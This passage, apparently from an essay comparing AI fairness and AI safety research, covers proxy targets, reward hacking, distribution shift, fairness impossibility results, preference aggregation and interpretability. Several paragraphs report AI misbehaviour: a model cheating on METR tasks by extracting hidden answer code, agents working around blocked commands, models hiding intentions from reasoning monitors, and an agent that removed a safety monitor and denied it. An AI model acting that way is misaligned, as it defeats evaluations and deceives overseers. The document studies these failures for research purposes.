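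Roytburg and Miller conclude that the barriers between the fields are more social and institutional than intellectual. The overlap in subjects supports this conclusion only if researchers who use the same heading are working on the same problem. Neither study follows citations, so neither shows whether people read work from the other field without taking part in it. Even a close resemblance between papers would not settle this, since only 5.3% of the pairs with matching passages that Doron-Arad and Mossel found were linked by a citation.

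### A test for a shared problem

Whether the two communities really share a problem depends on three questions:

1. **Is the structure the same?** If one replaces the names in a fairness problem with those in a safety problem, does the same difficulty remain, for the same reason?
2. **Does a method carry over?** Would a technique that works on one problem also work on the other, and would the same evidence show that it had worked?
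3. **Has anyone carried it?** Have researchers in one community actually used the other's method, and not merely recommended that someone should?

The two communities can work on problems with a similar structure but have nothing else in common, which is an opportunity to collaborate but not yet a collaboration. Machine unlearning, which tries to remove the effect of particular training data from a finished model, poses a similar problem for researchers with different aims. A privacy researcher may want to delete one person's records, and a safety researcher may want to delete knowledge of how to make a weapon, but both want the model to behave as if it had never seen certain data.

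Unlearning methods carry over only partly between privacy and safety research. A privacy researcher can check the result against a model retrained without the deleted records, but a safety researcher often can't say which data to leave out, because a model may piece together dangerous knowledge from ordinary chemistry texts. The same deletion technique might serve both, but each needs a different standard of success. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found only one ethics paper on unlearning, which suggests that few people have brought the technique to FAccT or AIES.

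## Wrong targets and misleading shortcuts

Designers often can't measure what they want, so they train a model on a proxy, something measurable that usually correlates with it. Even a model trained on the right target can fail if it learns a shortcut that works only on its training data. Fairness and safety researchers have both studied these failures, mostly under different names.

### A health score that predicted cost

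American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so they use commercial software to find the patients who need them most. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used product at a large academic hospital. They had its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, along with its inputs, its objective and the patients' medical records. Researchers who study commercial software usually have to guess at most of these.

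The hospital automatically selected patients whose scores were above the 97th percentile. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. The software predicted how much each patient would cost in the following year without using race as an input, and its predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059.

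Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for white patients, so a model that predicted cost accurately was bound to understate how ill Black patients were. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap, including difficulty with transport, the demands of work and childcare, discrimination by doctors, and distrust of the health system.

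Suppose a health system spends $1,000 on each unit of medical need in one group and only $700 in another. A patient with a predicted cost of $7,000 then has 7 units of need in the better-served group and 10 in the other, about 43% more. A more accurate cost prediction would not help, because both patients really will cost $7,000. On the same assumptions, a gap of 26.3% would mean the hospital spent about 79 cents on Black patients for every dollar spent on equally ill white patients. This is only a rough guide, because real costs don't rise in strict proportion to illness.

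Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models that differed only in their target. When the target was total cost, 14.1% of the patients in the highest-risk group were Black. The share was 21.0% for avoidable costs, such as emergency visits, and 26.7% for the number of active chronic conditions. The chronic-conditions model was worse at finding expensive patients. The patients it ranked highest accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for those the total-cost model ranked highest.

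The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. Changing the model's target to a combination of health and cost, with the same inputs and training process, reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. Obermeyer and colleagues concluded that "label biases are fixable" (a label is the outcome a model learns to predict).

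Later researchers have used the case to test other remedies. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* shows that when the target is biased, the choice of inputs matters too. An input may improve the prediction of cost because it reflects who can get to a doctor. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents a tool for comparing possible targets before anyone builds the full model, though someone still has to think of a better target and collect the data for it. The paper tries the tool on 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data.

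### Reward hacking and Goodhart's law

In AI safety, the best-known problem with proxies is reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its objective by means its designers did not want. In *Concrete Problems* (2016), Amodei and colleagues listed several causes, including Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In their example, an office-cleaning robot normally uses more bleach when it cleans more. If its designer rewards it for using bleach, it may pour the bleach down the drain.

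A mild case at OpenAI shows how training can produce such behaviour. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), its models began to mention goblins and gremlins unusually often after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company traced this to a reward for a playful "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward gave higher scores to answers that mentioned the creatures than to other answers to the same problem. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever scored well, so a small error in the scoring grew into an unintended habit.

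More capable models also look for such errors while they work on a task. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take to do it, that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. On one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its time horizon was about 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours if METR counted it as success. METR considers neither figure a reliable measure of what Sol can do. OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication, but METR says this did not change its conclusions.

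The hospital's software and Sol both did well on a proxy without achieving the goal, but for different reasons. The gap between cost and need existed before anyone wrote the software, and the risk score reproduced it. Predicting cost more accurately doesn't lower the cost of Black patients' care. A reinforcement learner, by contrast, tries many actions and repeats those that earn reward, so it tends to find cases where the proxy differs from the goal, including ones its designers didn't know about. Strictly speaking, Goodhart's law describes the robot better than the risk score, since cost was already a poor measure of Black patients' needs before it became a target.

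This difference affects how long a repair lasts. The health score improved by 84% after one change of target, and the model could not look for a flaw in the new target, as coding agents often do. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how developers of the Qwen models blocked certain commands that agents were using to cheat, and the agents tried to get around the block with others. Telling a model what its designers want may not help either. In tests that METR published in 2025, which Rogero reprints, a model hacked its reward in 80% of attempts with the original instructions and in 80% when it was also asked not to cheat. The rate was 95% when it was asked to use only methods the task's designer had probably intended.

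Rogero finds mixed evidence on whether reward hacking gets worse as models improve. Some comparisons show more hacking by more capable models, and one shows less. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that, in simple test environments, leading models scored well on the visible reward and badly on a hidden safety objective even without training on the task, and that reinforcement learning did not correct this. The paper therefore treats reward hacking as a structural result of giving capable models proxy objectives. If so, designers can't expect to remove it just by adjusting how a model explores or assigns credit to its actions.

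### Failures that an average hides

A model can also fail when its designers have chosen the right target. Suppose a classifier is right 98% of the time on common cases, which make up 90% of the data, and 60% of the time on the rest. Its overall accuracy is

0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 60% = 94.2%

The average accuracy looks good, but anyone who reports only the average will miss the failure. If the classifier is used in a place where half the cases are of the rarer kind, its accuracy falls to 79%, even though the classifier is unchanged. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on.

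Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, studied a common reason for such failures. They pasted photographs of birds onto new backgrounds to make Waterbirds, a dataset in which most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. A model can therefore classify most of the pictures correctly from the background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed a waterbird on land. An ordinary model reached 97.3% accuracy on average but only 60.0% on the combination of bird and background it classified worst.

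Their remedy was to change what training minimises. A model's loss is a number that measures how wrong its predictions are. If there are *m* groups, with average losses *L*₁ to *L*ₘ and shares of the data *p*₁ to *p*ₘ, ordinary training minimises the overall average:

*p*₁*L*₁ + *p*₂*L*₂ + … + *p*ₘ*L*ₘ

A group with a tiny share hardly affects this sum. Worst-group training, which Sagawa and colleagues call group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the largest loss instead:

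max(*L*₁, *L*₂, …, *L*ₘ)

The average loss over any mixture of the groups can't exceed the highest loss of any single group. A model that keeps that highest loss low will therefore keep working however the proportions of the groups change. For these groups, this makes the safety researcher's goal of robustness mathematically the same as the fairness researcher's goal of treating no group very badly.

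Group DRO did not work well at first. Large neural networks can fit their training data perfectly, so the training loss falls to almost zero in every group, leaving no worst group to improve. On a dataset of celebrity photographs, group DRO had 41.1% accuracy on the worst group, the same as ordinary training. It succeeded only when Sagawa and colleagues prevented a perfect fit, either by penalising large parameters heavily or by stopping training early.

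| Dataset | Smallest group in training | Ordinary training: average / worst group | Group DRO, stopped early: average / worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on land | 97.3% / 60.0% | 93.2% / 86.0% |
| CelebA (hair colour in photographs) | Blond men | 94.8% / 41.1% | 91.8% / 88.3% |
| MultiNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | Sentences that follow but contain a negation | 82.5% / 65.7% | 81.4% / 77.7% |

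Stopping early was not enough by itself. With ordinary training, it reduced accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group to 6.7%, because this training favored the common pictures over the rare ones.

These results made Waterbirds a standard test, but later work gives less reason to rely on group DRO. *Simple Data Balancing Achieves Competitive Worst-Group-Accuracy* (Idrissi et al., 2022) found that giving each group equal weight in the training data, or discarding examples from the larger groups, works about as well. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa et al., 2021) tested group DRO and similar methods on a collection of datasets with shifts that occur in practice, such as medical images from a new hospital. Models still did substantially worse on the shifted data than on data like their training data. Improving worst-group performance is still a good goal, but group DRO has no clear advantage over simpler ways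 of training for it, and none of these methods solves distribution shift in general.

One reason is that someone has to name the groups in advance and label the training examples accordingly. Sagawa and colleagues knew that the background was misleading because they had put it there. Rogero describes models that learned to detect pneumonia partly by recognising scans from hospitals where pneumonia was more common, and did much worse on unfamiliar scans. A researcher who didn't suspect that a model could tell which hospital a scan came from would not have grouped the scans by hospital. Rogero calls this reward hacking, which stretches the term, because the models were trained to predict the right target, the diagnosis, but learned an unreliable way of doing it.

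Amodei and colleagues wanted a system to perform well on known groups and also to recognise when it is performing badly in new conditions, so that it can act cautiously or ask for help. One approach they considered was to give more weight to training examples that resemble the cases the model will be used on. This works only if the same input still has the same correct answer in the new setting. They pointed out that nobody can test this assumption without labelled data from that setting, so the model may fail without warning.

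### Goals that match only in training

Safety researchers call a related failure in agents goal misgeneralization. The agent learns a goal that matches the intended one during training, then pursues the wrong goal when conditions change. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to reach a coin in a video game. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end, still avoiding obstacles skilfully.

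The agent earned the reward only by getting the coin, so the reward was correct and this was not reward hacking. But "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in every training level, so training did not favor either. The coin's position was misleading in the same way as the background in Waterbirds.

The agent's case is harder for two reasons. First, the bird classifier had 56 training pictures of waterbirds on land, whereas the agent had no training levels with the coin elsewhere, and worst-group training can't reduce the loss on a group with no examples. Second, a classifier that relies on the background gives wrong answers for birds on unusual backgrounds, whereas an agent with the wrong goal can still pursue that goal competently, which could make the results worse.

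Safety researchers worry most about cases where the misleading feature is the test itself. A model might learn to behave well when it seems to be under evaluation, and developers would then have no examples of how it behaves when it believes nobody is checking. METR noted that Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. METR also warns that if future models misbehave much less, they could have learned to evade detection. Fairness researchers who audit a hiring model seldom face this problem, because an ordinary scoring model doesn't reason about whether an application is part of an audit.

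The goblins are a milder example of the same kind of failure, in which behaviour spreads beyond the conditions it was trained under. OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy personality was on. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Yet during training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy instructions as with them. Some of the resulting answers went into the training data for later models, which strengthened the habit.

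### What moved between the fields

The problem of known groups most clearly passes the three-part test for a shared problem (same structure, transferable method, actual transfer). Sagawa and colleagues used the same method on images of birds with misleading backgrounds and on photographs in which hair colour correlated with gender. They cite Gebru's research with Joy Buolamwini on face-analysis software as an example of models that violate equity. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, supported their work. One of the colleagues, Tatsunori Hashimoto, had applied a related method to fairness a year earlier. Another, Percy Liang, had spoken about specifying AI systems at the 2015 NIPS symposium.

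The same few machine learning researchers worked on both problems and already shared their mathematics, so they didn't need a trading zone in Galison's sense. Methods may usually cross this way, since someone who belongs fully to neither community has little to translate. We can therefore learn little from this success about whether a sociologist at FAccT and an alignment researcher could work together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh observe that even on distribution shift, safety papers mostly study lost performance, while ethics papers often study lost fairness.

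Fairness methods for correcting proxies carry over only partly to safety, because the problem is only partly the same. Obermeyer and colleagues checked the cost score against independent evidence of illness, then helped build some of that evidence into the new target. This is riskier with a reinforcement learner, because it can learn to exploit a check that becomes part of its reward. According to Rogero, if developers train a model using a monitor that reads its written reasoning, the model may learn to conceal its intentions in that reasoning while continuing to cheat. METR accordingly praises OpenAI for not training against Sol's reasoning. Unlike fairness researchers, who can put the best available measure of need into the target, safety researchers have to keep some good measures out of it.

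The two fields show little sign of borrowing directly from each other on proxies. Obermeyer and colleagues cite no AI safety research, although *Concrete Problems* had appeared three years earlier. Rogero's review takes an example from medicine but cites no fairness research. Two reference lists are weak evidence, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also list reward hacking as a risk studied in safety papers, not ethics papers.

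The two fields sometimes arrive at similar methods anyway. To find the source of the goblins, OpenAI compared the rewards for answers to the same problem with and without the creatures. Auditors make a similar comparison when they test hiring models with paired applications. OpenAI does not mention discrimination audits, and its staff probably thought of the comparison themselves. Fairness researchers have long experience of how such comparisons can mislead, for instance when a name suggests class as well as race, and people who audit rewards could draw on that experience.

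### A better target in an unjust institution

Many people in AI ethics would object that changing the target leaves the underlying injustice in place. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, use the health score as an example of how machine learning can maintain inequity. They favour better models but warn that some problems need a different remedy. If ethnic origin influences nearly every piece of data, or if earlier corrections failed because people changed their behaviour in response, "an algorithmic solution would paper over a system that needs fundamental change". The second case is a form of Goodhart's law in which people, rather than an algorithm, find ways around the target.

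A new target changes who gets a place in the hospital's programme, but it does not create more places or remove the barriers that kept Black patients from getting care. *Promoting racial equity in digital health* therefore classes such a repair as remediating an immediate need, which it distinguishes from removing the power structures behind that need. *Introducing the Team Card* traces the bias to how the health systems defined the problem. They had to decide whether the programme was meant to save money or widen access to care, and a data scientist who only adjusts the model may never hear that discussion.

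The reply is that an institution's aims enter the software partly through the choice of target, so changing the target also changes policy. Obermeyer and colleagues estimate that the share of Black patients among those automatically selected would rise from 17.7% to 46.5% if equally ill patients had the same chance of selection. Those patients are ill now, and wider reform could take decades. Relying on doctors' judgement instead would have achieved little. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with an expected 18.3% if doctors had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

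This is a good reply when the programme helps the people it selects, as this one was meant to, but it is much weaker when selection harms them. Kusner and Loftus give the example of predictive policing, where a more accurate model would leave many of the ethical problems unsolved and could hide them. Even in the hospital's case, better software depended on a company's decision. Obermeyer and colleagues worked with the manufacturer without pay, and when they published, they could only hope that a future version would include the improvements.

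## Whose values a system should serve

The hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied had a fairly clear aim, to find its sickest patients, but its software predicted something else. In many other cases, people disagree about the aim itself. They may want a system to meet several requirements that can't all hold at once, or they may want different things from it. Fairness researchers faced this problem in 2016, in an argument about a risk score for American courts, and researchers who train chatbots on human judgements faced it a few years later.

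### Two ways for a risk score to be fair

ProPublica and Northpointe, the company that makes COMPAS, both correctly described the data on how the tool rated defendants' risk of reoffending, but they compared different things. ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have a high-risk rating. Northpointe replied that the rating meant the same for both groups, because about the same proportion of Black and white defendants who received it went on to reoffend.

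Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed how closely the two facts are connected. The proof rests on one equation:

FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

- *p* is the base rate, the share of a group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people with a high-risk rating who reoffend.
- TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of reoffenders who have a high-risk rating.
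- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders who have a high-risk rating.

Suppose a tool predicts reoffending in two groups of 1,000 people, with a PPV and TPR of 0.7 in each group. In the first group the base rate is 50%, so 500 people reoffend, and the tool rates 350 of them high-risk. Because only 70% of its high-risk ratings are right, it also gives that rating to 150 of the 500 people who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of 30%. In the second group the base rate is 20%. The tool rates 140 of the 200 reoffenders high-risk, along with 60 of the other 800 people, a false positive rate of 7.5%. Someone who does not reoffend is therefore four times as likely to be rated high-risk in the first group as in the second, although the tool is equally accurate for both groups on two sensible measures.

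In ProPublica's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. If the positive predictive value and true positive rate were equal for both groups, those base rates alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual gap was wider because COMPAS also flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that express a probability. They required that a score of 30% mean a 30% chance of reoffending in every group, that people who reoffend get the same average score in every group, and that people who don't reoffend also get the same average score in every group. All three conditions can hold only if the tool predicts perfectly or the groups reoffend at the same rate. Even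 meeting them approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal rates. The theorem applies equally to a judge's private estimates, so getting rid of the software would not remove the conflict. Kleinberg and colleagues say they do not intend to recommend which condition to give up.

The right choice depends partly on what a court does with the score. Chouldechova notes that some American tools direct high-risk people to support rather than punishment, in which case a false positive does much less harm. The base rate is also open to question because such tools usually count a new arrest as reoffending. This is another faulty proxy, since heavier policing of a neighbourhood raises its measured rate. A court that finds every option unacceptable can stop basing detention on the score, but no fairness formula includes that possibility.

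### How many opinions become one reward

Companies train chatbots partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback. An annotator reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. A separate reward model then learns to give each answer *a* a number, *u*(*a*), on the assumption that an annotator prefers *a* to *b* with probability

eᵘ⁽ᵃ⁾ / (eᵘ⁽ᵃ⁾ + eᵘ⁽ᵇ⁾)

Two answers with equal numbers each win half the time, and an answer whose number is higher by 1 wins about 73% of the time. Training finds the numbers that make the annotators' actual choices most probable. The chatbot then learns to produce answers with high numbers.

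This formula suits one slightly inconsistent person better than a crowd, because the reward model never learns who made which choice. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information hidden context. They proved that, given unlimited data and pairs drawn uniformly at random, the reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, an old voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others.

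Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

| | Share who prefer it to A | Share who prefer it to B | Share who prefer it to C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| **B** | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| **C** | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

B wins, although 60% of annotators prefer A to B. This result is defensible because everyone ranks B first or second, while 40% rank A last. But if the developers had left out C, which nobody ranks first, A would have won by 0.6 to 0.4.

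Annotators can also gain by lying, as Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude from voting theory. If slightly more than a third of A's supporters pretend to like B least, B's score drops below 1.2 and A wins. Paid annotators who judge scattered pairs probably seldom have the motive or the information to do this, but an organised group that rates answers in a public chatbot might.

Comparisons also leave out how much a choice matters to someone. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school pupils on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help poorer students pay for college, so training makes the chatbot mention the grants less. If 80% of users lose 1 point of benefit from seeing this information and 20% gain 10, users gain 1.2 points on average, yet four in five comparisons favor leaving the information out.

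Their remedy is a reward model that estimates a range of scores for each answer, with a wide range indicating disagreement. They tried it on data in which some annotators had judged how helpful answers were and others how harmless, and it detected the conflict between the two aims. When they penalised answers with a wide range, the model was much less likely to favour answers produced by a jailbreak. Someone still has to decide how large the penalty should be and on whose behalf to set it.

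### What the two results have in common

The fairness theorems concern predictions of an event that either happens or doesn't, so they don't depend on anyone's opinion. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that standard training combines people's preferences using a voting rule called the Borda count, but their theorem is not an impossibility result. The economist Kenneth Arrow had proved in 1951 that no rule for combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of modest conditions. One of them is that the group's order of A and B should depend only on how its members order A and B. The Borda count breaks this condition because the way people rank a third option, C, can change whether A or B comes out ahead.

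In both cases, a designer has to produce a single set of scores for a varied population. Several conditions on those scores each sound reasonable, but they are guaranteed to be compatible only in special cases, such as when base rates are equal or annotators all agree. The mathematics shows that the conditions conflict but gives no reason to prefer one of them. Perfect prediction would end the conflict over COMPAS, but a perfect record of what annotators want would not reduce the disagreement between the supporters of A and B.

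The two problems therefore pass the structural part of the three-part test only at this general level. No method follows from the shared structure, since a developer can't use an equation about error rates to decide how to weigh annotators. But the fairness auditor's practice of reporting results separately for each group would carry over well, because it would expose the Pell Grant failure, which wouldn't show up in average satisfaction.

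The two fields have borrowed from each other inconsistently. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) counts biased software in courts, hospitals and mortgage lending as real examples of AI misaligned with human values. Siththaranjan and colleagues' review of earlier work covers voting and economics but not the fairness theorems. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that when the two communities merely coexist, one can "rediscover" the other's concepts without citing it.

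### Pluralism, voting and public input

If no formula can settle which values a system should serve, people need an acceptable way to decide. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) argues that the task is to find principles that people with different moral beliefs can accept as fair, without first establishing which morality is true. Gabriel also distinguishes between a person's instructions, intentions, preferences and interests. For example, an instruction to order more whisky may go against the interests of the person who gives it.

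One response is to stop looking for a single answer. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) describes three ways for a model to reflect disagreement. Suppose 70% of a country supports assisted dying and someone asks the model whether it should be legal.

- An *Overton pluralistic* model sets out the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views that a society finds acceptable.
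- A *steerable* model faithfully adopts a perspective on request, such as that of a Catholic hospital.
- A *distributional* model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does, so it supports legalisation in about 70% of conversations.

Somebody still has to decide which views are reasonable, which perspectives a user may request or which population to copy. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that each aim needs its own kind of evidence. Survey benchmarks can test whether a model reproduces the 70%, but neither they nor an answer that changes on request can show that the model represents the Catholic hospital's reasoning faithfully. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) reports a related problem with models that make decisions for organisations. In one domain, models reached similar accuracy but differed greatly in how closely their decision process matched the organisation's,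 which checking the decisions alone would not have revealed.

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that developers should use social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into joint decisions. Developers would deliberately choose whom to ask, what to ask them and how to combine the answers. They could reject the Borda count, which scores options by their rank, or keep it for stated reasons. Any rule they pick will have some drawback, by Arrow's theorem, so the main benefit is that other people can see the choice and object to it.

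Participatory methods involve the public in choosing a system's values. In June 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit, asked 1,000 demographically representative Americans to propose and rank endings to a sentence about making AI safe for the public. According to CIP's *AI Risk Prioritization*, they cared more about good governance than about any specific risk. OpenAI had agreed beforehand to consider the results and respond. Anthropic and CIP went further that year by training a model on principles that about 1,000 Americans had written and voted on, and presented the work at FAccT in 2024. Participatory methods have thus passed between the two communities, but voting on general principles gives people less influence than helping to design a system that will affect them, which is what many fairness researchers mean by participation.

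### OpenAI asks a thousand people

In *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI measured how closely its choices about model behavior match the public's. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 sensitive prompts. A model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time on average. Disagreements were concentrated on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

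An average agreement of 80% could mean that everyone disagreed with a fifth of the rankings or that a fifth of the people disagreed with nearly all of them. The participants all read English, about a third lived in the United States, and OpenAI chose the prompts. The model that applied the Spec had also learned from human preference data, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than the Spec.

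*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) is a dataset of about 15,000 criteria for a good answer, which the same participants wrote and rated. Many of the criteria conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to avoid religious commentary and another was to include the Islamic context. Hitzig and colleagues also made a shorter version with up to four compatible criteria per prompt, which left out both of these. They acknowledge that the shorter version often reflects the biases of the dominant perspectives among participants.

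They then tested the criteria on new answers. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time, but the scores matched the crowd's combined order for about 75% of pairs. They computed the combined order by averaging each answer's position across participants, which amounts to a Borda count. The criteria therefore predicted the crowd's average ranking better than they predicted individual preferences, as one would expect when people disagree.

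### Who had a say in the 2026 Model Spec

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, remarks that few people would object to any of these values but that they often conflict. For example, an assistant that helps a user send a furious email respects the user's agency but may harm somebody else.

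OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes who writes and approves the spec. The account below also draws on the 2025 survey and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

| People | What they can decide |
|---|---|
| OpenAI staff | Anyone can propose changes, and staff from several departments approve the final text |
| Developers who build on the models | How their own applications behave, within OpenAI's limits |
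| Users | What the model does for them, within both sets of limits |
| The 2025 survey participants | Nothing directly: OpenAI adopted some of the changes their answers suggested and deferred or rejected others |
| The wider public | Nothing directly, but they can send feedback |

The Spec gives no separate role to people who don't use a model but are affected by it, such as a job applicant whose CV it summarises, though it does tell the model to attend to their circumstances. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI is asking the public where they disagree with the new balance, after already publishing the text.

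OpenAI says in its defence that it keeps firm rules to a minimum and lets users and developers change most of the rest. It argues that if its models obeyed only the instructions they judged good for society, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This is a good reason to leave users a lot of freedom. But someone has to decide which rules users can't change, and OpenAI said in 2025 that the higher a rule stood in its hierarchy, the less likely it was to adopt public suggestions about it. The public therefore has the least influence over the rules that bind everyone. OpenAI also says that "intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make", so it does not expect smarter models to remove the problem.

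### Whether obedience comes first

Many AI safety researchers think that getting a system to pursue any intended goal is a separate problem from choosing the goal, and should be solved first. The agent in the video game ran past the coin even though nobody disputed what it should do. OpenAI likewise says its models don't yet fully follow the Spec, partly because a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently elsewhere. According to Constantin, a week before the October update the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it, which hardly anyone would want, whatever their values. If developers can't prevent such behaviour, writing the Spec more democratically would improve the document but wouldn't make the model follow it.

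People in AI ethics can reply that "the intended goal" already assumes whose intentions count. In *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) observe that most technical discussion imagines one person with one AI agent, and they call for equally serious thought about aligning AI with a whole society. They also cite a long-standing concern that technology can lock in particular values and relations of authority. Reliable obedience would strengthen whoever controls the systems, including the landlord who wants to evict tenants early. If researchers solve obedience first and leave the choice of values until later, the systems' owners will make that choice in the meantime.

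Safety researchers are right that some failures, such as disabling a monitor, are bad under almost any set of values, so people can work on them without agreeing about politics. The technical and political problems are much harder to separate in training. Developers who fit one reward to many people's choices have a technical aim, to make a model follow human preferences, but the usual method also combines those preferences using a voting rule, the Borda count, whether or not the developers meant to choose one.

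## Explaining models and looking inside them

Once developers have decided what a model should do, they and the people it makes decisions about still need to find out how the trained model reaches those decisions. AI ethics and AI safety researchers write about the lack of explanations about equally often, but with different audiences in mind. Someone who is refused a loan wants to know why and whether the bank made a mistake, while a developer wants to know how the model will behave in untested cases.

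### One explanation for the applicant, another for the developer

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different to reverse a decision. Suppose a bank's model subtracts twice an applicant's debts from their income, both in thousands of pounds, and approves the loan if the result is at least 20. An applicant with an income of 34 and debts of 10 scores 34 − 20 = 14, so the bank refuses. It could explain that debts of 7 would have been low enough, since 34 − 14 = 20. The applicant can then pay off £3,000 or, if the bank's records include a debt they have already repaid, point out the error.

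The bank can find this explanation without looking inside the model, by varying the inputs until the decision changes. But there is usually more than one explanation. An income of £40,000 would also have been enough, and the bank chooses which explanation to give. If the model has hundreds of inputs, the bank can pick an explanation that is true but useless, or one that avoids an input it would rather not discuss.

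Developers who want to know what a model relies on in general can study its activations, the long lists of numbers that a language model computes from a text at each layer. A single number in such a list rarely has a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a second model that learns to rewrite the whole list, **x**, as a sum of a few parts that people may be able to interpret:

**x** = *f*₁**v**₁ + *f*₂**v**₂ + … + **b** + error

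Each **v** is a fixed direction called a feature, each *f* measures how strongly that feature is present, and **b** is a constant. Training penalises both the error and the total size of the *f*s, so most of them are zero for any given text. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used 64 times as many features as the list had numbers. They named a feature by reading the texts in which it was most active. The error still accounted for 1% to 15% of the variation in the activations.

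### Subtracting a concept

The clearest technical link between the two fields is a method for removing a concept from a model's internal representation. It began with word embeddings, which represent each word as a point, with words used in similar ways close together. In 2016 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues showed in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* that these embeddings contain gender stereotypes. They found a direction that separates words like "she" from words like "he" and removed it from words that should be neutral, such as most occupation names.

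The simplest way to do this is

*x*′ = *x* − (*x*·*v*)*v*

where *v* is a direction of length 1 and *x*·*v* measures how far the point *x* lies along it. For the point (3, 4) and the direction (0, 1), *x*·*v* is 3 × 0 + 4 × 1 = 4, so *x*′ is (3, 4) − (0, 4) = (3, 0). A word at (3, −4) would end up in the same place, so the result no longer distinguishes the two.

Removing one direction is often not enough, because other directions also carry traces of the concept. Suppose words associated with women average (3, 4) and words associated with men average (1, −4). Removing the second number's direction leaves averages of (3, 0) and (1, 0), so a classifier can still use the first number to guess the gender. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proved that a linear classifier, which only adds up weighted inputs, can learn nothing about a concept if and only if every group has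 the same average. The method of the same name makes the averages equal while changing the data as little as possible.

More flexible classifiers may still recover the concept. For example, if half of one group has the value −1, the other half has +1, and everyone in the second group has 0, both groups average 0 and LEACE changes nothing. A classifier can still tell the groups apart by checking whether the value is 0.

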